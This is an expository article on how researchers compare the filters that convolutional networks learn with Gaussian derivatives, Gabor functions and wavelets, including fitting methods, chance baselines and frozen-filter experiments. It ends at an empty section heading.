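# Comparing the filters that neural networks learn with Gabor functions, wavelets and other known filters

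## Learned filters and the known filters they are compared with

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes images, sound or other gridded data by sliding small arrays of numbers over them. Each array is a filter, or kernel, and its numbers are its weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the network does its task well. When researchers plot the weights of a trained network, many filters have familiar shapes, such as stripes that fade out towards the edges, a bright spot inside a dark ring, or a light patch beside a dark one. Mathematicians and engineers wrote down formulas for such shapes decades ago, in communication theory, signal processing and the study of vision. A filter is analytic if a formula with a few parameters gives its weights, without training. Researchers now compare learned filters with analytic ones in networks for vision, speech and fluid dynamics,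 among other areas.

### What a filter computes, and how training sets it

Take a row of six pixel brightnesses, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, a dark strip followed by a bright one. Lay the kernel (−1, 0, 1)/2 over the first three pixels, multiply each brightness by the weight on top of it, and add: (−2 + 0 + 2)/2 = 0. One pixel further on, the sum is (−2 + 0 + 8)/2 = 3. The whole output is 0, 3, 3, 0, which differs from zero only around the jump in brightness. The kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 turns the same row into 2, 3.5, 6.5, 8, a softened version of the step. This sliding weighted sum is convolution. (Mathematicians reverse the kernel before sliding it. Deep-learning software usually skips the reversal, which only changes the order in which one writes the weights.)

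On an image the kernel is a small square, and each layer of a network holds many of them. A layer's input usually has several channels, which are parallel images such as the red, green and blue parts of a photograph or the outputs of the previous layer. In a standard layer each filter spans all the channels, so it is a stack of small squares and is awkward to compare with a single formula. A depthwise convolution applies one flat kernel to each channel, and a later step mixes the channels. According to Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"*, a standard layer with C channels and k × k kernels has k²C² weights, while the depthwise version has k²C + C². With 96 channels and 7 × 7 kernels, the standard layer has 451,584 weights and the depthwise version has 13,920.

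Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In a convolution, the slope of the loss with respect to one weight is found by multiplying the error at each output position by the input pixel that the weight was applied to there, then adding up the products.

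Suppose the desired output for the row above is 0, 3, 3, 0, the loss is half the squared error, and all three weights start at zero. With a step size of 0.001, the first update gives (0.012, 0.030, 0.048), which looks nothing like an edge detector. Further steps still lead to (−1, 0, 1)/2, because no other three-weight kernel produces that output from that input. If the row is instead six equal pixels and the desired output is zero, every kernel whose weights sum to zero produces that output, and gradient descent stops at the one closest to the starting weights. So even with three weights, the trained shape can depend on the task, the data and the starting weights.

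In a real network only the final answer has a target, so training uses the chain rule to pass the error back through the later layers to each filter. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, trained an eleven-layer network in a typical way to sort small grey photographs into ten classes. They used 40,000 training images in batches of 64 and cut the step size tenfold whenever accuracy on held-out images stopped rising. The first layer had a single 11 × 11 filter, and the loss had no term for its shape.

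### Frequency response

Weights alone do not make it obvious what a filter keeps and what it removes. Waves do. One can write any row of pixels as a sum of sine waves, and a convolution changes only the height and position of each wave, never its frequency. The factor by which it changes a wave is the filter's frequency response. Let ω be the angle by which the wave advances from one pixel to the next, so that ω = 0 is a constant brightness and ω = π is a light-dark-light-dark alternation, the fastest pattern a pixel grid can hold. For a kernel (a, b, c) the response is

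H(ω) = a·e^(−iω) + b + c·e^(iω).

For (1, 2, 1)/4 the two exponentials combine into a cosine, and H(ω) = (1 + cos ω)/2. For (−1, 0, 1)/2 they combine into a sine, and H(ω) = i·sin ω. The i represents a quarter-wave shift, and the strength is |sin ω|. The table adds a third kernel, (−1, 2, −1)/4, which subtracts the image blurred by (1, 2, 1)/4 from the original. Its response is (1 − cos ω)/2.

| Input pattern | (1, 2, 1)/4 | (−1, 0, 1)/2 | (−1, 2, −1)/4 |
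|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One cycle per 8 pixels | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| One cycle per 4 pixels | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One cycle per 2 pixels | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The blur is a low-pass filter, so it keeps slow variation and removes fast variation. The difference kernel is band-pass, with its largest response at middle frequencies and none at the lowest and highest. The third kernel is high-pass. The response at ω = 0 is the sum of the weights, so a kernel whose weights sum to zero does not respond to constant brightness. None of the three is very selective, because a sharp cut between neighbouring frequencies needs a kernel with more than three weights.

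### The Gaussian and its relatives

The Gaussian is the bell curve,

g(x; σ) = exp(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)),

with one parameter, the width σ. As a filter it blurs. Its frequency response is exp(−σ²ω²/2), another bell, so it is low-pass, and a wider blur passes a narrower range of frequencies. The kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 is a crude Gaussian on a pixel grid with variance σ² = 1/2.

Differentiating a Gaussian g multiplies it by a polynomial. The first derivative, −(x/σ²)·g, has one positive and one negative lobe and responds most strongly at an edge. The second, ((x² − σ²)/σ⁴)·g, has a trough between two positive lobes, which suits it to detecting bars and lines. Ter Haar Romeny (2003), in the textbook chapter *Gaussian derivatives*, shows that the derivative of order n crosses zero n times and that its frequency response is proportional to ωⁿ·exp(−σ²ω²/2), which vanishes at ω = 0 and peaks at ω = √n/σ.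 Every derivative is therefore a band-pass filter. On a grid, blurring with (1, 2, 1)/4 and then taking differences with (−1, 0, 1)/2 is the same as applying the single first-derivative filter (−1, −2, 0, 2, 1)/8. Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, compares several other discretisations, including sampling the formula at pixel centres and integrating it over each pixel. Discretisations differ most when σ is small compared with a pixel.

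For images, the Gaussian is two-dimensional and may be round or elongated. The filter is its derivative in a chosen direction. The static version of the model in Lindeberg (2026), *An axiomatic theory of spatial and spatio-temporal receptive fields*, has four continuous parameters besides the order of the derivative: size, orientation, elongation, and the angle between the direction of differentiation and the Gaussian's long axis.

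Adding the second derivatives in the two image directions gives the Laplacian of a Gaussian,

∇²g = ((x² + y² − 2σ²) / 2πσ⁶) · exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²).

The Laplacian of a Gaussian is round, negative inside a circle of radius √2·σ and positive in a ring outside; with the sign flipped, it is a bright spot in a dark surround. It is tuned to a particular size but not to any orientation. The difference of Gaussians, a narrow Gaussian minus a wider one, looks almost the same because a Gaussian spreads according to the equation for diffusing heat, ∂g/∂s = ½∇²g, as its variance s = σ² grows. Two Gaussians of slightly different variance therefore differ by approximately the Laplacian times a constant. Lindeberg (2017), in *Normative theory of visual receptive fields*, uses this to connect the Laplacian with differences of Gaussians, which Rodieck had fitted to cells of the cat's retina in 1965.

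Scale-space theory is the main argument for preferring this family to others. It began with work by Iijima in 1962 and by Witkin and Koenderink in the 1980s, and it concerns which filters a vision system should apply first, before anything is known about the scene. Lindeberg assumes that the operation is linear and treats all positions alike, which makes it a convolution. Going from a fine scale to a coarse one should always be the same kind of step, so that two blurs in a row equal one larger blur. Blurring must also never create structure, meaning that as the scale grows, the value at a local maximum must not rise and the value at a local minimum must not fall. With some technical conditions, these assumptions lead to the diffusion equation, and with mirror symmetry the only solutions are Gaussian kernels, round or stretched. The diffusion equation meets the condition on structure because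 the Laplacian is never positive at a maximum, so the value there cannot rise.

Because differentiation commutes with linear filtering, the Gaussian's derivatives inherit these properties. If the image records the logarithm of brightness, doubling the light adds a constant everywhere, which a derivative filter removes, so the filter's output doesn't change. The axioms single out the Gaussian and allow its derivatives, but a designer still has to choose which orders of derivative to use.

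### The Gabor function

A Gabor function is a wave under a bell-shaped envelope. For an image,

G(x, y) = A · exp(−u²/2σᵤ² − v²/2σᵥ²) · cos(2πf·u + φ),

where u and v are the coordinates measured across and along the stripes. The parameters are the amplitude A, the two widths of the envelope, the frequency f, the phase φ and the orientation of the stripes, and two more numbers fix the position of the centre. With φ = 0 the function is even: a bar with flanks of opposite sign. With φ a quarter of a cycle it is odd and resembles an edge. Its frequency response consists of two bells centred on +f and −f along the chosen orientation, and the wider the envelope, the narrower the bells. That makes it band-pass in frequency and selective for orientation at once.

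The physicist Dennis Gabor arrived at the one-dimensional version from a problem in communication. A signal written as a function of time has sharp instants and no frequencies. Fourier analysis gives exact frequencies, but the waves last for ever. Gabor (1946), in *Theory of communication*, wanted a description in between, closer to how people hear. Any signal has a spread Δx in position (or time) and a spread Δω in frequency, each measured as a standard deviation of the signal's energy, and their product obeys

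Δx · Δω ≥ ½.

A short click covers many frequencies, and a tone must last for some time to have a precise frequency, so there is a limit to how precisely a signal can be located in both time and frequency. Only waves with a Gaussian envelope reach this limit exactly, and Gabor proposed building all other signals from them. John Daugman extended the argument to images in 1985. *Basis functions for early vision* (Michaelis and Sommer, 1994) summarises the result that, in two dimensions, the functions with the best joint localisation are waves in any direction with Gaussian envelopes of any elongation.

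The function that attains the uncertainty bound is complex-valued and combines an even and an odd Gabor function. A single filter in an ordinary network has real weights, so it is only one half of such a pair. In 1990 Stork and Wilson argued that Gaussian derivatives are optimal among real functions, and Lindeberg repeats their argument as a reason to doubt the Gabor model. But Michaelis and Sommer had already noted that the Stork and Wilson paper contains errors on this point and confuses Gaussian derivatives with a related family, the Hermite functions, which have a large joint spread instead of a small one. They cite Klein and Beutter for the view that reasonable measures of spread favour more or less Gabor-like shapes. The uncertainty argument still supports the general shape, a few ripples under a smooth envelope, but it doesn't single out one real formula.

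### Wavelets

A wavelet is a localised waveform ψ whose values average to zero. What makes it useful is the set of copies that one obtains by shifting and stretching it,

ψⱼₖ(x) = 2^(−j/2) · ψ(2^(−j)·x − k),

where each step in j doubles the width and k moves the copy along. In an orthogonal wavelet basis, the product of any two different copies sums to zero, so no copy duplicates information that another already carries, and the copies together can represent any signal of finite energy. The oldest example dates from 1909 and is due to Alfréd Haar: ψ equals 1 on the first half of the unit interval, −1 on the second half, and 0 elsewhere.

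On sampled data, the discrete wavelet transform uses a pair of filters. The Haar filters are (1, 1)/2, which averages neighbouring samples, and (1, −1)/2, which takes half their difference. (Dividing by √2 instead of 2 makes the transform exactly orthogonal.) With one result kept per pair of samples, the row 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 gives the averages 2, 2, 5, 8 and the half-differences 0, 0, −3, 0. The transform then applies both filters to the averages, and repeats this until a single average is left. The eight samples become 4.25, −2.25, 0, −1.5, 0, 0, −3, 0, from which additions and subtractions recover the original row.

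One of the two filters is low-pass, with response strength |cos(ω/2)|, and the other is high-pass, with strength |sin(ω/2)|. These responses are mirror images about the middle frequency, and their squares always add up to 1, so each filter keeps the energy that the other removes. A wavelet transform is defined by how its two filters relate to each other and across scales, so a single learned low-pass kernel is weak evidence of one.

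Engineers valued wavelets because they describe many signals with mostly zero coefficients. Half of the eight numbers above are zero, and the share grows with length. For a row of 1,024 samples that is constant except for one step, at most eleven Haar coefficients differ from zero. A description with few large coefficients is called sparse, and it is easy to compress or to clean of noise. Haar's filter gives zero only for constants. Ingrid Daubechies constructed orthogonal wavelets that also give zero for straight lines, parabolas and higher polynomials, using the shortest filters that can do so. Their coefficients are small wherever a signal is smooth. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, argued that the efficiency of a visual code has meaning only relative to the images it encodes, and tested Gabor-like codes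 on scenes with trees, rocks and bushes.

### Where the families differ and where they nearly coincide

Gabor functions and wavelets are defined differently, but many authors call shifted and rescaled copies of a Gabor function "Gabor wavelets". These copies are not orthogonal, and an even Gabor function does not average to zero. Its sum, as a fraction of the sum of its envelope, is exp(−c²/2), where c = 2πf·σ measures how many ripples fit under the envelope. That fraction is 0.61 for c = 1, 0.14 for c = 2 and 0.01 for c = 3. An even Gabor function with few ripples therefore lets through some constant brightness, while a Gaussian derivative lets through none. Lindeberg counts this against the Gabor model. He also objects that Gabor functions with round envelopes do not stay in their family when the image is stretched, as happens when a surface is viewed at a slant. *Orientation selectivity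 properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor models* (Lindeberg, 2023) derives a generalised version that does stay in its family, so the second objection applies only to the round form.

Gabor functions also have one more free parameter to fit than Gaussian derivatives, because their frequency is continuous, whereas the order of a Gaussian derivative is an integer. According to the same analysis, this extra parameter strongly affects how sharply a Gabor filter is tuned to orientation. For Gaussian derivatives, the sharpness depends only on the order and the elongation.

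Gabor functions and Gaussian derivatives can, however, be very hard to tell apart by shape. Michaelis and Sommer fitted Gabor functions to Gaussian derivatives in one dimension, with both scaled to unit energy, and measured the size of the remainder, e. The last column below gives the normalised correlation between the two curves, which is 1 − e²/2.

| Gaussian derivative | Gabor c = 2πf·σ | Remainder | Correlation |
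|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.5% | 0.9999 |
| Second | 2.29 | 10% | 0.995 |
| Third | 2.62 | 6% | 0.998 |

The first row describes an edge detector. At c = 1, only about two-thirds of a cycle fits within two standard deviations of the centre on either side, so the odd Gabor function has one positive and one negative lobe. As c shrinks towards zero, its match with the first derivative of a Gaussian becomes exact, because the sine approaches a straight line, and a straight line times a Gaussian is that derivative. Gaussian derivatives and Gabor functions also converge at high orders, where a derivative of order n approaches a Gabor function whose envelope is √2 times as wide and whose c is √(2n + 1). Ter Haar Romeny notes that a Gabor function crosses zero infinitely often and a derivative only n times, but the extra crossings lie far out, where the envelope is almost zero, and would fall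 outside the kernel on a 7 × 7 grid.

Learned filters differ much more from any formula than these formulas differ from one another. The single first-layer filter in Bertoni and colleagues' network became radially symmetric and had a correlation of 0.937 with the best-fitting Laplacian of a Gaussian. By the same conversion, that leaves a remainder of about 36%, several times the gap between a second derivative and a Gabor function. The filter matches a centre-surround shape well, but this correlation gives little reason to prefer the Laplacian to a difference of Gaussians.

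The families can also be derived from many of the same assumptions. Ter Haar Romeny describes a derivation that starts from the assumptions that yield the Gaussian and obtains the Gabor function by also requiring the filter to be tuned to one frequency. Relaxing other assumptions gives further families. Michaelis and Sommer remarked that the computer vision literature already contained a vast number of "optimal" filters, each optimal for its own criterion.

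A network instead learns its filters from examples and a loss, neither of which contains a formula for them. Lindeberg and colleagues report that a modern image network limited to eight kernels modelled on Gaussians and their derivatives classifies photographs almost as accurately as one that learns its filters freely. Lindeberg's explanation is that the axioms describe constraints that the visual world places on any system that learns from it, and that a sufficiently good learner may converge to the same solutions. If so, a match between learned and known filters would be evidence about images as well as networks.

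There are also simpler explanations for why a trained filter might look like a Gabor function or a Gaussian derivative. Any antisymmetric three-weight kernel is a multiple of (−1, 0, 1), whatever the data. Starting weights can remain after training, as they did with the row of equal pixels. And a formula with eight adjustable numbers will fit a fair range of smooth blobs. It is therefore unclear which explanation the resemblance supports.

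## How a learned filter is tested against a known one

Most comparisons begin with a plot of the weights, which can reveal unexpected patterns and misfits. Bertoni and colleagues, for example, saw that some of the 64 filters in their network's next layer resembled neither Gaussians nor Gabor functions. But small differences between weights can matter and are hard to see, so researchers usually go on to compare the filters numerically. They choose which weights to examine, remove differences in scale, sign and offset, fit the parameters of a formula, compute a score, and compare that score with the one expected by chance. A poor choice at any step can produce a false match or hide a real one.

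### Choosing the weights

In the first layer of an image network, a kernel acts directly on pixels. In later layers, a kernel acts on the outputs of earlier filters, so its weights don't describe what the network does to the image. A blur in one layer and a difference in the next can also act together as a first-derivative filter, which neither layer stores.

Most networks put a nonlinear step between layers, often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For any one image, each ReLU either passes its input or blocks it, so the network acts on that image as a linear filter. If the network also has no bias terms (constants added to a layer's outputs), its output is exactly J·x, where x is the image and J, the Jacobian, lists how strongly each output depends on each input pixel. Each row of J is the effective filter for one output. *Discovering shared interpretable operations in image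 compression autoencoders* (2026) extends this method, from earlier work by Mohan and colleagues, to networks that compress images. The effective filters change from one image to the next, so a match with a known filter on one image may not hold on another.

The average score also depends on which filters it includes. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, cite their earlier survey of 3 × 3 kernels, in which the majority looked random or defunct. An average over only the clearest filters will therefore overstate how well the network's filters match overall. Bertoni and colleagues reported a mean correlation of 0.926 for the 48 of their 64 filters that correlated best with fitted Gabor functions, so the mean for all 64 must be lower.

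### Scale, sign and offset

If every weight in a filter triples, the next layer can undo the change by dividing its own weights by three. A ReLU in between makes no difference, provided the factor is positive. A change of sign can be undone in the same way only if no ReLU intervenes. Scale therefore rarely matters to a comparison, and sign often doesn't. The cosine similarity between a learned kernel k and a template t ignores scale:

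cos(k, t) = Σ kᵢtᵢ / (‖k‖ · ‖t‖),

where ‖k‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It is 1 for identical shapes, −1 for the same shape with the sign reversed, and 0 for unrelated ones. Correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each filter's mean weight, so it also ignores any constant offset.

Ignoring the offset, a constant added to every weight, is harder to justify. Lindeberg and colleagues ignore it because bias terms later in the network can compensate for it. But the offset changes the filter's output by that constant times the sum of the inputs under the kernel. A bias is a fixed number, so it cancels this change exactly only if the sum is the same everywhere in the image.

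The offset can also change a fit. Lindeberg and colleagues analysed eight filters that Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues had extracted from a trained image network in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025). The extraction forced each filter's weights to sum to zero, so the zero sums don't show that the network ignores constant brightness. One of the eight filters is a blob. Because a Gaussian's weights sum to 1, Lindeberg and colleagues had to choose a new offset before fitting a Gaussian to the blob. Their choice reduced its measured variance from about 2.4 squared pixels to 0.7.

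### A worked example with three weights

Suppose training produces k = (−0.9, 0.1, 1.1), and the candidate is the difference filter t = (−1, 0, 1). The products of matching weights add up to 0.9 + 0 + 1.1 = 2. The lengths are √2.03 and √2, so the cosine similarity is 2/(√2.03 × √2) ≈ 0.993. Subtracting the mean weight of k, 0.1, from each of its weights leaves exactly t, so the correlation is 1.

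Yet the weights of k sum to 0.3, so k gives 30 on a flat patch of brightness 100 and 60 on one of brightness 200. The difference filter gives 0 on both. At a faint edge, where the three pixels are 100, 100 and 110, the difference filter gives 10 and k gives 41, which is less than k gives on the brighter flat patch.

How much this matters depends on the images. If pixels were independent random numbers with mean zero, the outputs of the two filters would have a correlation of 0.993, the same as the cosine similarity. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Suppose that brightness has variance 1 around its mean, with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours and 0.95² between pixels two apart. The output of t then has variance 2 − 2·0.95² = 0.195. The offset in k adds an uncorrelated signal with variance 0.1² · (3 + 4·0.95 + 2·0.95²) = 0.086, so the correlation between the two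 outputs falls to √(0.195/0.281) = 0.83. In smoother images, the offset accounts for more of k's output because the output of a difference filter is smaller.

### Fitting the parameters

A template with adjustable parameters θ, such as a Gabor function with its widths, frequency and orientation, must be fitted to the kernel k before it can be scored. The usual method is least squares, which minimises the sum of squared differences between k and A·t(θ) + b. For any given θ, simple formulas give the best amplitude A and offset b. The share of the kernel's variance left unexplained is then 1 − r², where r is the correlation between k and t(θ), so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% unexplained.

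The other parameters have no such formula, so software starts from a guess and improves it in steps. The search can get stuck at a poor solution. Trying many starting points, or searching a coarse grid first, reduces that risk.

Least squares is also only one of several fitting criteria. Lindeberg and colleagues fitted their filters in six ways. Four minimised either squared or absolute differences, with the same width in both directions or with separate widths. The other two matched how far the weights spread out from the centre. For the blob, every method gave a width between 0.55 and 0.64 pixels. For one edge filter, however, the horizontal width ranged from 0.36 to 0.64 pixels, and for another the vertical width ranged from 0 to 0.46. These filters deviate more from their formulas than the blob does, and each criterion distributes the mismatch differently, so there is no single correct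 width for them.

### Scores that arise by chance

Subtracting the mean from three weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution leaves two degrees of freedom, so the resulting kernel lies in a plane, where all directions are equally likely. Its correlation with the template (−1, 0, 1) is the cosine of the angle between them. The absolute correlation exceeds 0.9 when the kernel lies within 25.8° of the template or its negative, which covers 4 × 25.8/360, or 29%, of all directions. Cosine similarity, which keeps the mean, exceeds 0.9 in absolute value for only 10% of random kernels, so subtracting the mean nearly triples the rate of false matches.

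Adding another free parameter to the template makes the test even weaker. One such template is a mixture of a first and a second difference, α(−1, 0, 1) + β(−1, 2, −1). Setting α = (c − a)/2 and β = b/2 exactly reproduces any kernel (a, b, c) whose weights sum to zero. The correlation is therefore 1 for every such kernel, trained or not, so the score can't distinguish learned filters from untrained ones.

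A larger random kernel is less likely to match a template by chance, because it has more ways to differ from it. Each extra parameter in the template makes a chance match more likely. The table shows the share of random kernels with an absolute correlation above 0.9, for a fixed template and for the best-fitting mixture of two or four independent shapes.

| Kernel | Fixed template | Mixture of two | Mixture of four |
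|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weights | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 weights | 3.7% | 19% | 100% |
| 7 weights | 0.6% | 3.6% | 34% |
| 3 × 3 weights | 0.09% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

When a mixture of p shapes is fitted to random kernels with n weights, the average r² is p/(n − 1). Eight shapes would explain, on average, a sixth of the variance of a random 7 × 7 kernel, and all of the variance of a random 3 × 3 one. This is only a rough guide for a Gabor function, because some of its eight parameters are inside the cosine and the exponential and don't simply add shapes together. It is safer to run the same fit on random kernels and measure the scores.

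Random kernels can also be too easy a comparison. Trained filters are often smooth, which leaves them few degrees of freedom, but kernels with independent random weights are almost never smooth. If a 7 × 7 kernel is a random mixture of four equally strong smooth patterns, and the template is a mixture of the same four, the chance of a match is the same as for a kernel with five independent weights, not 49. A stricter comparison uses random kernels with the same covariance as the trained ones, so that pairs of weights vary together to the same degree. *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (2022) gives a formula for drawing such kernels for large depthwise layers. Fitting the same network's filters before training shows how much of the match comes from the starting weights.

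Bertoni and colleagues reported no comparison with random or untrained filters. Their round filter has 121 weights and its formula has only one shape parameter, so independent random weights would practically never reach its correlation of 0.937. Random weights that vary smoothly across the filter might come closer. It is harder to guess how well random filters would match Gabor functions, because those fits used more parameters and only 49 weights per filter.

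### Frequency responses

For a single linear filter, comparing complete frequency responses gives the same correlation as comparing weights, because the Fourier transform preserves sums of products. Comparing only the strength of the response, without the phase, gives a different result. For example, (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1) then match perfectly, because they are the same filter shifted by a pixel. Plotting the response also shows at which frequencies two filters differ. In the worked example, k and the difference filter differ most at zero frequency, where k has a response of 0.3 and the difference filter has none. At middle frequencies, both have a strength of about 2.

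Researchers can also measure frequency responses deep inside a network, where no stored kernel describes what a unit does to the image. De Jong, Paredes-Valles and De Croon (2022), in *How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow*, did this with FlowNetS, a network that estimates how each part of a scene moves between two video frames. Using a method from studies of the visual cortex in animals, they showed the network moving waves and recorded each unit's response. They then fitted a nine-parameter model to the responses, consisting of a Gabor function in space and time followed by a gain, a bias and a ReLU. They used a grid search to find the spatial frequency, temporal frequency, orientation and phase that produced the strongest response. They then fitted the gain, the bias and the three widths by least squares, using responses along three lines through that peak.

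In the deepest layer of the network's first half, 592 of 1,024 units responded to the waves, so the fits describe only those. Most fitted well. De Jong and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors that an average would have hidden. Some edge-sensitive units also responded to waves 180° from their preferred direction, where the fitted function predicts no response, perhaps because they detect both dark-to-light and light-to-dark edges. Other units had two or more separate peaks, which might mean that they detect one object passing in front of another.

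The ReLU limits this method because it turns every negative response into zero, which hides any component more than 90° out of phase with the strongest one. The fits therefore could not separate units tuned to expansion or rotation from units tuned to translation, and De Jong and colleagues had to test for expansion and rotation with other stimuli.

### Comparing many filters at once

Clustering groups kernels by similarity without assuming a formula. It can show that a few shapes recur, which fitting a single template cannot. In *Unveiling the Unseen* (2024), Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues analysed millions of trained depthwise kernels and found recurring patterns in all layers. In fluid dynamics, researchers cluster the kernels' spectra instead.

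The centre of a cluster is an average, and averaging removes whatever the members do not share. Suppose that a hundred kernels of equal strength each have a correlation of 0.6 with a template, and that their remainders are unrelated to one another. The average of the kernels has a correlation of 0.99 with the template. A formula can fit a cluster centre almost perfectly and still fit the individual filters poorly, so it is worth scoring both.

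Another approach is to fit a known function to every filter and compare the distribution of the fitted parameters with a theory's predictions. A wavelet transform, for instance, requires widths that double from one scale to the next. In FlowNetS, the preferred orientations covered all directions, but the preferred half wavelengths clustered around 200 pixels. De Jong and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the chairs in the training images averaged 200 pixels in size, and half the width of a unit's receptive field was 192 pixels. The distribution alone cannot separate the influence of the data from that of the architecture, but training the same network on smaller chairs might.

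Parameter distributions are also informative only if each fit determines its parameters precisely. Low-frequency odd Gabor functions have nearly the same shape as the first derivative of a Gaussian, so a wide range of frequencies fits an edge filter about equally well. A histogram of the fitted frequencies may therefore mostly reflect the fitting software's starting values.

### When no single filter matches

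Sometimes a network uses a known filter that none of its kernels resembles. For example, the kernels (−0.3, −0.8, 1.1) and (−1.1, 0.8, 0.3) each have an absolute correlation of only about 0.7 with both the first difference (−1, 0, 1) and the second difference (1, −2, 1). But their sum is (−1.4, 0, 1.4) and their difference is (0.8, −1.6, 0.8), which are multiples of those two filters. If both kernels act on the same channel, a later layer can apply either filter, up to scale, by adding or subtracting their outputs.

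Gavrikov and Keuper prove the general version. A spatial convolution followed by a 1 × 1 convolution, which only mixes channels, is equivalent to a single convolution whose filters are mixtures of the original ones. Training can therefore reach the same overall function with many different sets of filters, so the individual filters are not identifiable. These sets share the same span, which is the collection of all filters that one can build by mixing the filters in a set.

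Lindeberg and colleagues use this idea to explain why their set contains one-sided differences such as (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Half their sum is the centred first difference, and subtracting one from the other gives the second difference. They add that a depthwise network never mixes its kernels this way, because each kernel acts on a different channel. The argument therefore applies only loosely, to the layer as a whole. A ReLU or a normalisation step between the two layers also prevents exact mixing.

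To compare spans, one can calculate how much of each analytic filter's energy the best weighted sum of learned filters reproduces. This result also has to be compared with what random filters would achieve. Any two independent three-weight kernels that sum to zero can reproduce every other such kernel, so a perfect match at that size is not evidence that the learned filters resemble the analytic ones. Eight random 7 × 7 kernels that sum to zero reproduce, on average, only a sixth of the energy of a given zero-sum filter of the same size.

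In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) compared whole layers through the covariance of their kernels. The eigenvectors of the covariance are the spatial patterns along which the kernels vary most. From the second layer of a standard image network onwards, the leading patterns were much the same in every layer. They were also similar across three image datasets, and remained similar when the training labels were random.

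A match between a known formula and an eigenvector of the learned filters' covariance is weak evidence that any one filter resembles the formula, because symmetry alone can give eigenvectors familiar shapes. For example, if three-weight kernels and their mirror images occur equally often, (−1, 0, 1) is always an eigenvector of their covariance, even if no kernel looks like it.

The weights that mix channels can't be compared directly between networks, because the fifth channel of one network has no particular counterpart in another. Guth and Ménard first find the rotation that brings the two networks' outputs for the same images as close together as possible, then compare the weights. They also measure a low and a high reference value for their similarity score. The low value is the similarity between a covariance and a randomly rotated version of itself. The high value is the covariance's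 similarity to an estimate from a new random sample of neurons, which is below a perfect score because the sample is finite. Studies that report correlations with Gabor functions rarely give either value.

### Substitution and frozen filters

None of these scores shows whether the network depends on the remaining differences. To find out, researchers replace the learned filters in a trained network with analytic ones, keep everything else the same, and measure how well the network performs. In the three-weight example, this would show whether the response to constant brightness was useful. In *We Need Far Fewer Unique Filters Than We Thought*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) replaced thousands of filters with the closest linear transforms of a small set of filters and lost little accuracy. The test cannot show whether the offset matters if each replacement can have its own scale and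 offset, as in the version Lindeberg and colleagues used.

Performance can drop sharply even when the known filters closely match the learned ones, because the rest of the network has adapted to the original filters and small errors can build up over many layers. When Lindeberg and colleagues substituted their fitted filters, accuracy on the ImageNet photographs fell from 83% to between 61% and 66%, but it reached 82.5% when they trained the other weights around the best set. They had fitted that set by matching the spread of the weights, so the filters with the smallest squared error were not the best substitutes.

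A small drop can also mislead, because some layers hardly matter. Gavrikov and Keuper cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who reset entire layers of trained networks to random values with little harm to performance. A useful control is to put random or deliberately wrong filters in the same positions.

Training a network around frozen filters avoids the problem of adaptation, but it only shows whether the analytic filters are sufficient for the task, and random filters may be sufficient too. Gavrikov and Keuper froze all the 3 × 3 filters in a ResNet-18, a common image network, at their random starting values and trained the rest on ImageNet. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 73% with ordinary training. When they used 64 times as many random filters and a 1 × 1 layer to mix them, accuracy rose to 72.5%, so the shapes of small filters hardly matter if there is enough mixing.

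Larger kernels make the test more informative. Trained 9 × 9 filters vary mostly near the centre, and mixtures of independent random weights reproduce this pattern poorly, so the gap between random and learned filters grows with kernel size. But random kernels with a realistic covariance narrow the gap. According to *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, networks that start with such kernels often perform nearly as well, or better, when the kernels are left untrained as when they are trained. A set of analytic filters therefore needs to outperform these random kernels before its results can be attributed to the filters' exact shapes.

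In *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) ran a frozen-filter test with several controls. They gave a modified ResNet18 only 16 spatial filters, all 3 × 3 edge detectors, and trained the layers that mix channels. The network had to recognise 102 types of flower after training on 2,040 images.

| Spatial filters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
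| 16 edge filters, frozen | 80.7% |
| 16 edge filters at the start, then trained | 80.1% |
| 16 random filters, frozen | 74.0% |
| 16 random filters at the start, then trained | 74.5% |
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 73.4% |

The edge-filter network's seven-point lead over the ordinary network reflects both its filters and its modified architecture. The modified architecture matches the ordinary network even with frozen random filters, and using edge filters instead adds the remaining 6.7 points. Without the random-filter comparison, the whole lead could be mistaken for an advantage of edge detectors over learned filters.

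The edge filters' span cannot explain their advantage over random filters. The 16 edge filters span eight dimensions, the space of all 3 × 3 kernels that sum to zero, and 16 random kernels would normally span at least as much. Part of the advantage might come from the zero sums, since Linse and colleagues say only that the random filters were drawn from a uniform distribution, which doesn't guarantee that they sum to zero. Testing random filters adjusted to sum to zero would settle this. The benefit also depends on the task, because the ordinary network did clearly better on two of the six datasets, scoring 94.3% to 92.2% on small photographs of ten everyday classes and 58.5% to 53.0% on birds.

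Training kept accuracy high when it started from edge filters, but raised it by only half a point when it started from random ones. Edge filters were better for this task, yet gradient descent from a random start did not find them or anything equally good.

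## Codes learned from natural images, compared with cells in the visual cortex

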